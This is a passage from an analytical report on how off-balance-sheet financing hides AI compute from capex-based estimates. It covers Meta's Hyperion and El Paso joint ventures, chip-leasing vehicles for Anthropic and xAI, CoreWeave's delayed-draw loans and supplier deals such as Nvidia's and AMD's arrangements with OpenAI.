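Beignet's notes run until about 2049, but Meta could leave in 2033. To protect the investors, Meta gave the venture a residual value guarantee that covers the first 16 years of operations. Meta may have to pay if it ends a lease or declines to renew it, and if certain other conditions are met. For each property, the most it would owe is:

payment = agreed threshold − fair value at the time

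If the property is worth more than the threshold, Meta owes nothing. The thresholds for the whole campus total about $28 billion and decline over time.

Suppose Meta leaves after four years and the total threshold has by then fallen to $25 billion. If the campus is then worth $15 billion, Meta owes up to $10 billion. If it is worth $26 billion, Meta owes nothing. The initial threshold is slightly above the $27.3 billion of notes, which suggests that the parties set it to protect the lenders.

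Meta has recorded no liability for the guarantee because it considers a payment improbable. American accounting rules require a company to record such a guarantee only when a payment becomes "probable", according to *Moody's opinion threatens to derail off-balance-sheet data centre deals* (2026), an article in the capital-markets trade publication IFR.

Together with the "reasonably certain" test for renewals, this rule can leave out an obligation that is very likely to arise in some form. Suppose there is a 60% chance that Meta renews, a 25% chance that it leaves and pays under the guarantee, and a 15% chance that it leaves and owes nothing. Neither the renewal nor the guarantee payment is likely enough to record, even though there is an 85% chance that Meta will owe more than the first four years' rent.

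If Meta started to record a liability, it would probably mean that Meta expected to leave some of the buildings and that their value had fallen. It would not be evidence of growth in compute.

Companies must separately disclose the most they could lose on a vehicle like this. Meta reported $45.95 billion in its 2025 annual report and $45.99 billion for March 2026 in its next quarterly report. The March figure consists of the $2.37 billion stake, $12.31 billion of rent, the guarantee of about $28 billion and Meta's remaining contributions to construction, which by subtraction are about $3.3 billion.

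Meta would lose the full amount only if it paid for its share of the construction and four years' rent, then left a campus that had become worthless while the threshold was still at its highest. The figure is 70% larger than the cost of the campus because it adds the rent and the guarantee to Meta's investment in the same buildings. It is useful for judging Meta's financial risk, but adding it to capex would greatly overstate spending on compute.

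### Why Meta does not consolidate the venture

A company normally consolidates every company it controls, meaning it combines their accounts with its own. Control usually depends on votes. For some entities, known as variable interest entities, votes don't reliably show who has control, so accountants look at who makes the important decisions and who gains or loses from them.

The test has two parts, which deepquarry and McKenna, in *Beyond the hype*, quote from the accounting guide of EY, Meta's auditor. A company must consolidate the entity if it has both:

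- the power to direct the activities that most affect the entity's economic performance
- an obligation to absorb losses, or a right to receive benefits, that could be significant to the entity

If Meta had to consolidate Hyperion, the venture's construction spending would count toward Meta's capex. Deepquarry and McKenna, who write accounting newsletters, note that consolidation would also add billions of dollars of debt to Meta's balance sheet. Adding the full $27.3 billion would increase Meta's long-term debt, which was $58.7 billion in March 2026, by almost half.

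Meta could hardly argue that its possible losses, up to $46 billion, are insignificant, so it justifies not consolidating the venture by its lack of power over it. Meta concluded that the decisions with the greatest effect on the venture are those about remarketing the campus, such as negotiating with future tenants and selling individual properties, and it does not direct those decisions. Meta does manage the construction and will manage the property, but it judged these activities less important.

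A reasonable argument supports this view. Meta has promised $12.31 billion of rent, less than half the campus's cost. If it leaves after four years, the investors' return will depend heavily on who rents or buys the buildings next, which Meta will not decide.

Critics doubt that remarketing will matter so much. In November 2025 Jonathan Weil, a Wall Street Journal columnist who had questioned Enron's accounting in 2000, called some of Meta's assumptions implausible given the size of the campus and how closely its design fits Meta's needs. Meta will occupy the whole site and decides whether to renew. If it is likely to stay for 20 years, its decisions about construction, operation and renewal could easily matter more than the search for new tenants, which may never happen. The guarantee also weakens Meta's case, because Meta would bear much of the loss if the campus were hard to let.

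The dispute depends largely on how likely Meta is to leave, which outsiders can't observe. S&P acknowledged that the site's importance to Meta's business would normally be a reason to consolidate, according to IFR, but decided the structure gave Meta enough freedom to leave.

EY accepted Meta's treatment and gave the accounts an unqualified opinion. It also listed the decision as a critical audit matter, a label for material issues that require especially difficult or subjective judgment from the auditor. EY wrote that auditing Meta's conclusion was "especially challenging" because it took judgment to identify the most important activities and decide who directs them.

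Weil called this a red flag in February 2026. Deepquarry and McKenna disagree, pointing out that auditors use the label for all kinds of complex issues and that it implies neither approval nor suspicion of aggressive accounting. They still consider this one informative because it was new that year and concerned an unusual transaction. Staff at the US Securities and Exchange Commission had also warned in December 2025 that AI data centers raise difficult questions about consolidation.

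Deepquarry and McKenna are right about what the label means, but EY's explanation confirms that the answer depends on judgment. IFR's *Hyperion irony* (2026), an opinion column, argues that another auditor could reach a different conclusion on a similar deal. Two companies with the same buildings and chips could then report capex figures that differ by the full cost of the shell.

The column also questions why Meta borrowed through Beignet, since it had little debt for its size and would have paid less interest on its own bonds. The price of the notes rose by about 10 points when trading began, which suggests that investors would have accepted a lower interest rate.

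### How Moody's and S&P treat the guarantee

Rating agencies adjust company debt themselves, so their figures can differ from the accounts. S&P, which Beignet had hired to rate the notes, added nothing to Meta's debt for the guarantee. An independent appraisal had valued the campus well above the threshold, so S&P reasoned that Meta would owe nothing even if it left. S&P said it would keep monitoring the gap between the appraised value and the threshold, and might change its view.

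Moody's took a more cautious position in February 2026, in the report that also added up the hyperscalers' leases. It said it might add an amount to a company's debt to reflect likely renewals and guarantees. David Gonzales, who co-wrote the report, told IFR that Meta's accounting, though it followed current rules, was "not in line with the expected economics of this transaction". He said Meta's disclosures earlier that month had prompted the agency's comments, and that Moody's would consider each deal separately.

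Moody's has the stronger argument on the value of the guarantee. Few companies could use a 2 GW campus, and Meta would be most likely to leave if demand for AI computing had fallen. That fall would also reduce the value of the buildings, so an appraisal made during a boom is a poor guide to what they would be worth if Meta had to pay. S&P's approach is easier to defend if Meta leaves for its own reasons while other companies still need the space.

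The disagreement matters for compute estimates mainly because it produces different debt figures for the same company. If Moody's adds an amount for Hyperion, Meta's adjusted debt will rise without any change in its chips. An estimator who uses growth in debt as a sign of new hardware should check whether the figures include such adjustments.

### The El Paso copy and "shadow borrowing"

IFR expected the Moody's report to make hyperscalers hesitate over such deals. Five months later, Meta (2026) announced a very similar venture with the investment manager BlackRock for a campus in El Paso, Texas.

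| | Hyperion | El Paso |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | October 2025 | July 2026 |
| Owner of the other 80% | Blue Owl funds | BlackRock funds |
| Capacity | 2.064 GW | 1 GW |
| Development cost | $27 billion | $14 billion |
| Cost per gigawatt | $13.1 billion | $14 billion |
| Debt on the partner's side | $27.3 billion | $12.5 billion |
| Initial guarantee threshold | $28 billion | $13 billion |
| Meta's leases | Four years, renewable to 20 | Four years, renewable to 20 |
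| Expected start | 2029 | 2028 |

The development cost again covers buildings, power, cooling and connectivity, and again matches Epoch AI's figure for a shell. The debt is 89% of the cost, compared with 101% for Hyperion. In both deals the initial guarantee exceeds the debt by 3% to 4%, which is further evidence that it is meant to protect the lenders. Meta did not say in the announcement whether it would consolidate the El Paso venture.

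At closing, Meta was to contribute land and unfinished construction worth about $2.3 billion and BlackRock was to pay in $4.9 billion, with about $1 billion going back to Meta. Meta had already disclosed in its accounts that in March 2026 it approved a plan to transfer $1.48 billion of data-center assets, mostly land and unfinished construction, to a third party for joint development. These were probably the El Paso assets at an earlier stage of construction. Meta also reports payments for assets it is about to transfer on a separate line of its cash flow statement, outside purchases of property and equipment. These payments came to $118 million that quarter, so the usual capex figure can omit some construction spending even before a venture exists.

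The El Paso announcement also shows how headline figures can mislead. Meta describes the campus as an investment of "over $10 billion from Meta", but its 20% share of the development cost is only $2.8 billion. The larger figure may include servers, or money that BlackRock's investors will now provide. Adding it to the venture's $14 billion could count the same buildings twice. The announcement also doesn't show how much of the $10 billion would pay for chips.

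Central bankers are concerned about the debt in these ventures. *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026), from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own, calls the ventures "shadow borrowing", meaning obligations that work much like debt but lie mostly outside company balance sheets. In the typical deal it describes, which closely resembles Hyperion, a vehicle builds or buys the data center with money from private lenders, while the hyperscaler takes a minority stake, signs long-term contracts and often provides guarantees.

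BIS notes that such deals replace upfront capex with operating expenses over many years. At Hyperion and El Paso, this applies to the buildings but not to any servers Meta buys. The BIS description also covers contracts to reserve computing capacity, which can keep the chips out of the hyperscaler's capex too. Converting total shadow borrowing into compute therefore requires knowing how much of it pays for buildings and how much for chips.

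The practice appears to be spreading. In *Building AI on credit*, another BIS publication, Eren (2026) finds that a rising share of AI capex relies on long-term debt and complex off-balance-sheet arrangements. According to 张, in *国际清算银行：AI泡沫与“循环融资”崩塌，或成全球金融体系最大风险之一*, the BIS annual report of June 2026 describes third parties building more of the data centers and leasing them to hyperscalers under long contracts with exit clauses. It also warns that the terms of AI financing deals are often opaque and that borrowers may pledge the same asset more than once. If they do, adding up the loans would overstate the assets behind them.

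By November 2026, the European Central Bank counted more than $4 trillion of AI commitments off the books of large technology companies (Lichtenberg, 2026, *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'*). That is about three times Sean's figure of $1.3 trillion for the five hyperscalers' leases that have not yet commenced, so the bank's total must include other kinds of commitment or more companies.

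## Vehicles that own chips, and loans secured on chips

The Hyperion and El Paso ventures keep buildings out of Meta's capex, but the servers inside will probably still appear there. Other AI developers have put the chips in a separate company. This removes far more of the information an outside estimator needs, because the chips cost more than the buildings and are what the estimator is trying to count.

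The 400 MW data center from the earlier example, with $12 billion of hardware in a $5.6 billion shell, shows the difference. The estimator again assumes that 68% of capex pays for hardware.

| What the developer rents from a vehicle | Reported capex | Hardware the estimator infers | Hardware in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $17.6 billion | $12.0 billion | $12 billion |
| Shell only | $12.0 billion | $8.2 billion | $12 billion |
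| Chips only | $5.6 billion | $3.8 billion | $12 billion |
| Shell and chips | $0 | $0 | $12 billion |

The table leaves out finance leases. An estimator who learns that the developer rents its building shell can correct the error by raising the hardware share of capex to 100%. If the developer rents its chips instead, no hardware share gives the right answer, because the remaining capex paid for the building and cooling. The problem also recurs every few years, because chips wear out or become outdated much sooner than buildings do.

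Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, rents both. It spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). The capex formula converts that spending to about 7,000 GB200 chips, or 18,000 H100e. Epoch AI's median estimate of the compute Anthropic was using at the end of 2025 is 1.19 million H100e.

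### AI XPV Platform

In June 2026 investors agreed to lend $34.5 billion to a company that buys Google's TPU systems and leases them to Anthropic. Broadcom, which develops TPUs with Google, guarantees most of the debt. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) calls the borrower AI XPV Platform and describes the deal in detail.

Broadcom was at first a party to the contracts. Broadcom (2026) wrote in its quarterly report that on June 8 it arranged for an "investor partner" to take over both the agreements to buy the racks and the related leases to a customer. 董静 (2026) reported in *标杆“芯片融资”交易*, on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, that the investment firm Apollo led the financing and that its subsidiary Atlas SP Partners became the vehicle's owner by putting in $800 million of equity.

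Debt therefore supplies almost 98% of the vehicle's $35.3 billion. It comes in three tranches, or layers, which differ in who gets paid first if money runs short:

| Tranche | Amount | Interest rate | Broadcom's backstop |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 (senior) | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US Treasury yields | Yes |
| A2 (senior) | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes |
| B (junior) | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No |

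Banks bought the A1 notes. Buyers of the A2 notes included Athene, Apollo's insurance business, which wants safe long-term debt to match what it owes its policyholders. The B investors are repaid only after the others and rely on Anthropic's payments and the resale value of the racks. They earn 2.75 percentage points more than the A2 investors, partly because they lack Broadcom's backstop and partly because they are repaid later. Epoch AI therefore treats 2.75 points as the most that the backstop could be worth to A2 investors.

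The lenders release the money in about 16 stages over a little more than a year, as racks arrive. Epoch AI expects them to have paid out about $24 billion by summer 2027. Apollo (2026) describes the draw schedule as "multi-year", so some of the remaining $10.5 billion may come later. Paying in stages protects the lenders, because the vehicle never owes much more than its racks cost.

Anthropic leases the racks for five years, and its rent pays the interest and gradually repays the debt. If Treasury yields are 4%, the average interest rate across the three tranches is about 6%. Repaying $34.5 billion in equal installments over five years would then cost about $8.2 billion a year, or $41 billion in total. For 1 GW of equipment, that is $8.2 million per megawatt per year. Adding the $1.6 million assumed earlier for a shell gives $9.8 million, close to the $9.7 million that IREN charges Microsoft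 for capacity with chips. The match is partly luck, since IREN's price also has to cover running costs and profit, but it suggests the calculation is about right.

If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom can take over the lease or have the racks sold. Accounts differ on what Broadcom owes after that. The Paypers' *Apollo and Blackstone close USD 35 billion chip financing deal for Anthropic*, drawing on the Financial Times, describes a promise to cover missed interest. According to 华尔街见闻, which cites Bloomberg, Broadcom must pay the A1 and A2 investors whatever they are still owed after a sale. Broadcom's filing supports the broader version, because it gives a maximum exposure of $29 billion, while five years of interest on the senior notes would come to less than $9 billion.

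Broadcom's maximum exposure is slightly less than the $30 billion of senior notes, probably because Anthropic will have repaid part of the early releases before the last racks arrive. The exposure grows as racks arrive and shrinks as Anthropic pays, so even an exact figure for a given date would not show how many racks were installed.

### Whose accounts show the chips

| Party | What its accounts show | Capex for the racks |
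|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Future rent in a footnote, then a lease asset and liability as racks arrive | None in cash spent on property and equipment |
| AI XPV Platform | Racks, or a claim on future rent, and up to $34.5 billion of debt | Yes, but it publishes no accounts |
| Broadcom | Revenue from the hardware it supplies, and the backstop in a note | None |
| Apollo, Athene and the banks | Investments and loans | None |
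| Google | Possibly revenue from its part in the TPU business | None |

So no listed company's capex includes this $35 billion purchase of AI hardware. The purchase equals about 6% of the $574 billion that KBRA gives as the capex of seven large companies.

*Anthropic, the financing before the filing*, by Cape Fear Advisors, points out that the notes are on the vehicle's books because the vehicle owns the hardware. Anthropic will probably still have to record a liability of similar size. A five-year lease covers 83% of the life of a chip that lasts six years, and the rent repays nearly the whole purchase price. Either fact would usually make this a finance lease under the tests described earlier. Anthropic would then add each batch of racks to its assets when that batch's lease commenced.

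The most useful line in Anthropic's accounts for an outsider is therefore the value of new lease assets in each period, although it combines chips with buildings. Before a lease begins, it appears only in the footnote on leases not yet commenced, which totaled about $321.4 billion on June 30, 2026. The rent on the AI XPV racks could account for about an eighth of that total.

Before Anthropic filed its prospectus, outsiders had to piece the deal together from other companies' disclosures. Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, found the vehicle's debt spread across four companies' filings. Estimators who work this way can easily count the same racks more than once, because the racks appear as Broadcom's sale, the vehicle's debt and Anthropic's lease.

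Google's capex can also mislead outside estimators. Someone who assumes that Google owns every TPU would credit it with these racks, which it neither paid for nor controls.

### The $63 billion successor

Broadcom, Apollo and the investment firm Blackstone presented the June deal as the start of a program to enable more than 20 GW of capacity by the end of 2028. At the first deal's cost per gigawatt, 20 GW would require about $690 billion, so the target is weak evidence of how much capacity anyone has paid for.

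A second large deal followed on October 26, 2026. Broadcom's *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026) describes a new SPV that will buy Broadcom's AI chips and networking equipment and lease them to Anthropic, with deliveries starting in 2027. Broadcom again supports the senior debt, this time by guaranteeing the equipment's residual value up to the amount of that debt.

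Senior debt makes up about $43.5 billion, or 69%, of the total, according to KSL's *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion*, a Reuters story. In the June deal, Broadcom backed 87% of the debt. Investors in the new vehicle are therefore providing about $19.5 billion without Broadcom's support, more than four times as much as in June, which suggests they have become more willing to rely on Anthropic and the chips. Moody's warned that Broadcom's risk would rise if it made several such deals in a short time.

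At the first deal's cost per gigawatt, $63 billion would buy about 1.8 GW. None of that capacity existed when the companies announced the deal, and a newer generation of chips may cost more per gigawatt.

Anthropic has committed to pay $125.2 billion in rent, which includes interest, for a five-year lease of TPU capacity, and Broadcom has agreed to lend it up to $42 billion towards that rent, according to KSL's *Exclusive-Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*, also from Reuters. If the new vehicle's racks fall under this lease, adding these two figures to the $63 billion would count some of the equipment three times. Repaying $63 billion over five years at 6% interest would take about $75 billion, so the lease probably covers more equipment than this one vehicle will buy.

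### The vehicle for xAI's Colossus 2

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, used a chip-owning vehicle before Anthropic did. Bloomberg Law's *Meta, xAI Spread Risks of AI Splurge With Off-Balance-Sheet Debt* (2025) put its financing in the same class as Meta's Hyperion deal, but what the two vehicles own is quite different. Meta's holds a campus. xAI's was set up to buy Nvidia chips for Colossus 2, its second large data center in Memphis, and rent them to xAI.

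The investment firm Valor Equity Partners organized a vehicle called Valor Compute Infrastructure to own chips and rent them to xAI. Press reports in October 2025 put the plan at $20 billion, with about $7.5 billion of equity and up to $12.5 billion of debt secured on the chips. Nvidia was to invest up to $2 billion of the equity, and xAI was to rent the chips for five years. In January 2026 Apollo announced that its funds had led $3.5 billion of financing for the vehicle's $5.4 billion purchase, which included GB200 chips.

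| | AI XPV Platform | Valor Compute Infrastructure |
|---|---|---|
| User of the chips | Anthropic | xAI |
| Equipment | Google TPU systems | Nvidia systems |
| Planned funding | $35.3 billion | $20 billion |
| Equity share | 2% | About 37% |
| Length of lease | Five years | Five years |
| Supplier's role | Broadcom backs senior debt | Nvidia invests in the equity |

The xAI vehicle needed far more equity because no company with a strong credit rating had promised to repay its lenders. Its owners would lose more than a third of the vehicle's total funding before the lenders lost anything. In Anthropic's vehicle, Broadcom's promise provides most of the lenders' protection. Debt therefore pays for a smaller share of the hardware at xAI, so each dollar of chip-backed debt corresponds to more hardware there than at Anthropic.

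The January purchase came to $5.4 billion, just over a quarter of the $20 billion originally planned. At $47,000 per GB200 chip, that buys about 115,000 chips rather than about 425,000. Anyone who treated the October headline figure as installed hardware would have counted nearly four times as many chips as the January announcement supported.

SpaceX has since acquired xAI and presumably took on its obligation to pay the rent. The acquisition would not by itself turn the vehicle's past purchases into SpaceX capex. SpaceX also does not use all the compute it controls, since it rents capacity in its Colossus data centers to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month.

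### CoreWeave's delayed-draw loans

CoreWeave, the best-known neocloud, borrows against chips but keeps them on its own balance sheet. It mainly uses delayed-draw term loans, in which lenders commit a maximum sum and the borrower can draw it in stages over a fixed period. CoreWeave arranged $2.3 billion of such loans in 2023 and $7.6 billion in 2024. In July 2025 it added $2.6 billion to buy and maintain equipment for a contract with OpenAI.

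The loans work roughly as follows:

1. A customer signs a contract for several years of computing capacity and agrees to pay whether or not it uses the machines.
2. CoreWeave puts the contract and the servers into a subsidiary created for the loan.
3. Lenders commit the money and take the servers, the contract and the subsidiary's bank accounts as collateral.
4. The subsidiary draws on the loan as it buys servers, up to limits that depend on their cost and on the payments due under the contract.
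5. Once the servers are running, the customer's payments cover operating costs, then interest and principal. CoreWeave receives what is left.

The customer's contract matters to lenders at least as much as the chips. A creditworthy customer that has promised to pay provides cash every month, whereas a lender that seizes several thousand servers has to find someone to run or buy them. Lenders therefore look closely at who the customer is, and a neocloud with idle chips and no contract would struggle to borrow on similar terms.

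CoreWeave's borrowing subsidiary is also an SPV, but CoreWeave owns it, operates the servers and keeps the profit, so it has to consolidate the subsidiary. The servers appear in CoreWeave's capex and assets, and the drawn loans appear among its debts, so capex is a good guide to what CoreWeave owns. OpenAI uses the servers but records the cost of a service, so capex can't be used to estimate how much compute OpenAI uses.

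Even for CoreWeave, capex is a much better starting point than debt for estimating chip counts. Suppose a neocloud buys $1 billion of servers, or about 21,300 GB200 chips at $47,000 each. Its customer pays $150 million in advance, lenders supply $750 million and the neocloud provides the remaining $100 million. Dividing the loan by the price per chip gives about 16,000 chips, 25% too few. If the neocloud later refinances with a cheaper $750 million loan, adding up the two announced loans gives about 32,000 chips, 50% more than it owns.

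As with Oracle, the usual 68% hardware share is too low for a neocloud that leases its buildings.

### Selling chips and renting them back

In a sale-and-leaseback, a company raises cash by selling an asset and renting it from the buyer while continuing to use it. Anthropic never owned AI XPV Platform's chips, although Cape Fear Advisors describe the vehicle as leasing them "back" to Anthropic. The vehicle took over orders for new racks, so there was no earlier Anthropic purchase for estimators to find.

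The Information, a technology news site, reported in September 2025 that Nvidia had agreed to rent about 18,000 chips for about $1.5 billion in total from Lambda, a neocloud that had bought them from Nvidia. Nvidia's researchers were to use the chips. An estimator working from Nvidia's sales would correctly identify Lambda as the owner but would wrongly attribute the chips' use to Lambda as well.

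A developer that sells its chips but keeps using them has already reported the original purchase as capex, and most companies don't subtract the proceeds of a later sale. Its total past capex is therefore still a fair estimate of the compute it uses, but overstates what it owns. If the buyer also reports its purchase as capex, an industry total counts the same chips twice.

American accounting rules prevent some of this. If the seller has in effect kept the chips, for example because the leaseback qualifies as a finance lease, the transaction doesn't count as a sale. The seller keeps the chips on its balance sheet and records the cash as a loan. A five-year leaseback of fairly new chips would often be treated this way.

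### How chip life and resale value set the terms

Lenders want their money back before the chips lose most of their value. The length of a loan therefore depends on how long they expect the chips to earn rent, and its price depends partly on what the chips would fetch if the customer left. For equal yearly payments, the arithmetic is:

annual payment = (L − R ÷ (1 + i)^n) × i ÷ (1 − (1 + i)^−n)

L is the loan, i the interest rate, n the number of years, and R the part of the debt that the lender expects to be repaid at the end from resale of the chips.

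The annual payment of $8.2 billion given above would repay the $34.5 billion in Anthropic's vehicle over five years at 6% interest, without relying on resale. If lenders counted on only four years of rent from the chips, the payment would rise to about $10 billion. If they let 20% of the debt be repaid by selling the racks after five years, it would fall to about $7 billion.

By the same arithmetic, the assumption changes the size of the loan when the annual payment is fixed. A customer who can pay $8.2 billion a year supports $34.5 billion of debt over five years but only $28.4 billion over four, which is 18% less for the same racks.

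AI chips probably have a useful life of three to six years, but nobody yet knows where in that range it falls. CoreWeave depreciates its servers over six years. Anthropic's five-year lease doesn't settle the question, because Anthropic has to pay for the whole term even if better chips make these obsolete after three years. Lenders with a Broadcom guarantee have even less reason to estimate resale prices carefully.

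The guarantee matters most if Anthropic defaults early. Suppose the vehicle draws all its debt on one day and Anthropic stops paying after two years. About $21.9 billion would still be outstanding, including $4.5 billion of junior debt if the vehicle repays the senior notes first. If the racks sell for 60% of their original cost, they raise $21.2 billion. The senior investors are repaid in full, the junior investors lose $0.7 billion and Broadcom pays nothing. If the racks sell for 40%, they raise $14.1 billion, so the junior investors lose everything and Broadcom owes $3.3 billion.

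The number of working chips is the same in both cases. A default would change who uses them and could cause large losses for investors without reducing the world's compute.

Interest rates are a weak guide to expected chip life. CoreWeave paid 9.62 percentage points above the benchmark rate on its 2023 loan and 4 points above it in July 2025. Lenders may have grown more confident about resale values, but CoreWeave had also become a larger, listed company with a record of repayment, and more lenders were competing for its business.

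### From a loan to installed capacity

The parties to AI XPV Platform disclosed both the money and the approximate power, so its chip-backed debt can be converted into capacity, which is rarely possible. The $34.5 billion is meant to pay for more than 1 GW of systems. At Epoch AI's typical hardware cost of $30 billion per gigawatt, that would buy 1.15 GW, which is consistent with the disclosed figure.

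Assuming exactly 1 GW gives a cautious estimate of $34.5 billion per gigawatt. The table applies this figure to the committed debt and then to the amount lenders have released. The last column uses Epoch AI's estimate of the density at Abilene, 864 H100e per megawatt.

| Measure | Debt | Capacity | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committed in June 2026 | $34.5 billion | 1.00 GW | 864,000 H100e |
| Drawn by summer 2027, as Epoch AI expects | $24 billion | 0.70 GW | 601,000 H100e |
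| Running by summer 2027, if racks take three months to start work | $18 billion | 0.52 GW | 451,000 H100e |
| Drawn by early December 2026, at an even pace | $12 billion | 0.35 GW | 301,000 H100e |

If lenders released about $2 billion a month, as assumed in the last two rows, an outsider who treated the June announcement as installed capacity would have had an estimate almost three times too high six months later.

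The megawatt figure is more reliable than the H100e figure, because Abilene uses Nvidia chips and these racks hold TPUs. Converting the debt directly into chips can give a badly wrong count. Dividing the committed debt by $47,000 per chip gives 734,000 GB200s, or 1.86 million H100e, which is more than twice the figure in the table, and the vehicle isn't buying GB200s. Anyone estimating the chip count should start from the TPU model and the number of racks, and use the debt only to check that the total is affordable.

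Separate companies have borrowed about $15.2 billion to build 1.43 GW of data-center capacity for Anthropic, with Google supporting part of the rent. These buildings are there to house the vehicle's racks, so adding their capacity to the vehicle's 1 GW would double-count compute.

From 2027 on, the vehicle's outstanding debt will become a steadily worse guide to how many chips it owns. Halfway through a five-year lease with equal payments, Anthropic would have repaid about 46% of the debt, while every rack could still be running. An estimator should therefore add up the amounts drawn rather than use the remaining balance, and subtract chips only when there is evidence that they have been retired.

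## Suppliers that invest in or guarantee their customers

Broadcom's backstop for AI XPV Platform helped finance purchases of Broadcom's equipment. Nvidia, AMD, Google and Microsoft have backed customers in other ways with money, shares or credit. Critics call these arrangements circular deals because some of what the supplier provides can return to it as sales.

A running chip adds the same compute no matter who paid for it. Outside estimators risk miscounting compute when they rely on announcements, which mix binding orders with conditional promises and plans that never became contracts.

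| Form of support | What the supplier gives | What the supplier's accounts show |
|---|---|---|
| Equity | Cash, in return for shares in the customer | An investment, and full revenue when it sells the chips |
| Warrants | The right to buy the supplier's own shares very cheaply | Lower revenue, because the warrants count as a discount |
| Guarantee | A promise to cover the customer's rent or debt, or to buy capacity it can't sell | Mostly a footnote giving the largest possible payment |

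### Nvidia's investment in OpenAI

In September 2025 Nvidia and OpenAI signed a letter of intent under which OpenAI would deploy at least 10 GW of Nvidia systems and Nvidia would invest up to $100 billion in stages as each gigawatt came into use. A letter of intent describes a deal the parties hope to make, but usually doesn't oblige either party to complete it.

In its next quarterly filing, quoted by Wccftech, Nvidia warned that there was "no assurance" of a definitive agreement with OpenAI. Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, told investors in December that the companies still had not completed an agreement, according to Fortune (2025). By the end of January 2026 the talks had broken down, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Bloomberg's *Nvidia Halts Plan to Invest $100 Billion in OpenAI, WSJ Says* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief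 executive, told reporters the $100 billion "was never a commitment" and that Nvidia would consider each funding round separately.

In February the companies replaced the plan with a $30 billion purchase of OpenAI shares, according to eWeek's *Nvidia and OpenAI Rewrite a $100B Idea Into a $30B Bet* (2026). Nvidia has probably paid most or all of it. In the six months to July 26, 2026, Nvidia bought $42.4 billion of equity, and its holdings of securities that don't trade on a market, such as stakes in private companies, rose by $28.9 billion to $51.2 billion, according to a company filing (2026). Both figures are consistent with full payment, but they combine many investments.

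The change affects compute less than the headline figures suggest. At the density Epoch AI estimates for Abilene, 10 GW would hold about 8.6 million H100e, five times what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. An outsider who added that capacity to a forecast in September 2025 would have relied on a document that included no chip order. But the smaller investment doesn't mean OpenAI's plans shrank by 70%, since other investors and lenders can pay for the same equipment. Tech Times' *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B* (2026) predicted that OpenAI would receive its first systems of the new Vera Rubin generation in autumn 2026.

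Even the original plan, at $10 billion per gigawatt, would have paid for only between a fifth and just over a quarter of the equipment Nvidia sold. Nvidia's estimate for a campus in Ohio, described below, implies sales of $35 billion to $47 billion per gigawatt. The $30 billion investment doesn't correspond to any particular number of gigawatts. If OpenAI spent it all renting capacity at the $9.7 million per megawatt per year that IREN charges Microsoft, it could rent 1 GW for about three years.

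### Microsoft, Nvidia and Anthropic

In November 2025 Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion. Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of computing capacity from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Anthropic had until then relied mainly on chips from Google and Amazon, and would begin with up to 1 GW of Nvidia systems.

The money can move in a circle when Nvidia buys Anthropic shares, Anthropic pays Microsoft for cloud services, and Microsoft buys Nvidia systems to provide them. However, the two investments together come to at most half of the $30 billion, and Anthropic can spend the cash on anything. The rest has to come from Anthropic's customers or other investors.

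Anthropic committed to a purchase, while both investors gave only upper limits on what they would invest. Nvidia did later invest in Anthropic, according to *Nvidia poured $58.1 billion into AI companies' stock in 9 months* (Osmonbekov, 2026). By August 2026, Nvidia had announced investments of nearly $50 billion in leading AI developers, according to Fortune (2026). The $30 billion for OpenAI and the $10 billion for Anthropic would make up most of that.

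The $30 billion is a total, so it does not determine the size of a cluster. At IREN's price it would buy about 3.1 gigawatt-years, which could mean 1 GW for three years or 600 MW for five. As with any cloud contract, the servers appear in the capex of the provider, in this case Microsoft, or in another company's capex if Microsoft rents them from that company.

### AMD's warrants for OpenAI

AMD, Nvidia's main rival in graphics processors, announced in October 2025 that it would supply OpenAI with 6 GW of its chips over several years. AMD gave OpenAI a warrant to buy up to 160 million AMD shares, about a tenth of the company, at one cent each, but did not invest in OpenAI.

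OpenAI earns the shares in stages. The first batch becomes available with the first gigawatt, which the companies planned to start deploying in the second half of 2026, and the rest as purchases grow to 6 GW. AMD's share price must also reach a series of targets, ending at $600, and OpenAI must meet technical and commercial milestones.

If the share price reached $600 and OpenAI met every condition, the shares would be worth $96 billion, or $16 billion for each gigawatt. That is more than half of the $30 billion that Epoch AI gives as the typical cost of a gigawatt of computing hardware. OpenAI could sell shares to pay for chips, and AMD's other shareholders would bear the cost because they would own a smaller part of the company.

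Warrants also affect estimates based on AMD's sales. American accounting rules treat shares given to a customer as a discount, so the supplier subtracts their grant-date value from revenue. Suppose AMD invoices $20 billion for a gigawatt of equipment, and the matching part of the warrant was worth $3 billion when granted. AMD would report $17 billion of revenue, and an outsider who divided that by the invoice price per chip would undercount the chips by 15%.

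The 6 GW figure is firmer than the 10 GW in Nvidia's letter of intent because AMD and OpenAI signed a definitive agreement. But most of the 6 GW has yet to be delivered, and even on schedule, only the first gigawatt would have started to arrive by December 2026. AMD's disclosures about the warrant can help outsiders follow progress, since OpenAI earns shares only as deliveries proceed. If OpenAI earns no shares, though, the chips may be late, or they may have arrived while AMD's share price was below its target.

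### Google's support for Fluidstack's leases

Fluidstack is a neocloud that runs data centers for Anthropic in rented buildings. It is a young private company, so lenders would hesitate to finance a building that depends on its rent alone. Google solved this by promising to cover losses if Fluidstack stops paying rent. Google benefits because the data centers give its TPUs somewhere to run, and it also owns about 14% of Anthropic.

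The table combines Epoch AI's figures for the five sites with the guarantee terms from *Neoclouds*, Measured AI's analysis of the industry's leases. The sites will have a total of 1.43 GW of IT power.

| Project | Developer | IT power | Debt | Debt per MW | What Google guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lake Mariner | TeraWulf | 378 MW | $3.20 billion | $8.5 million | An amount equal to the debt |
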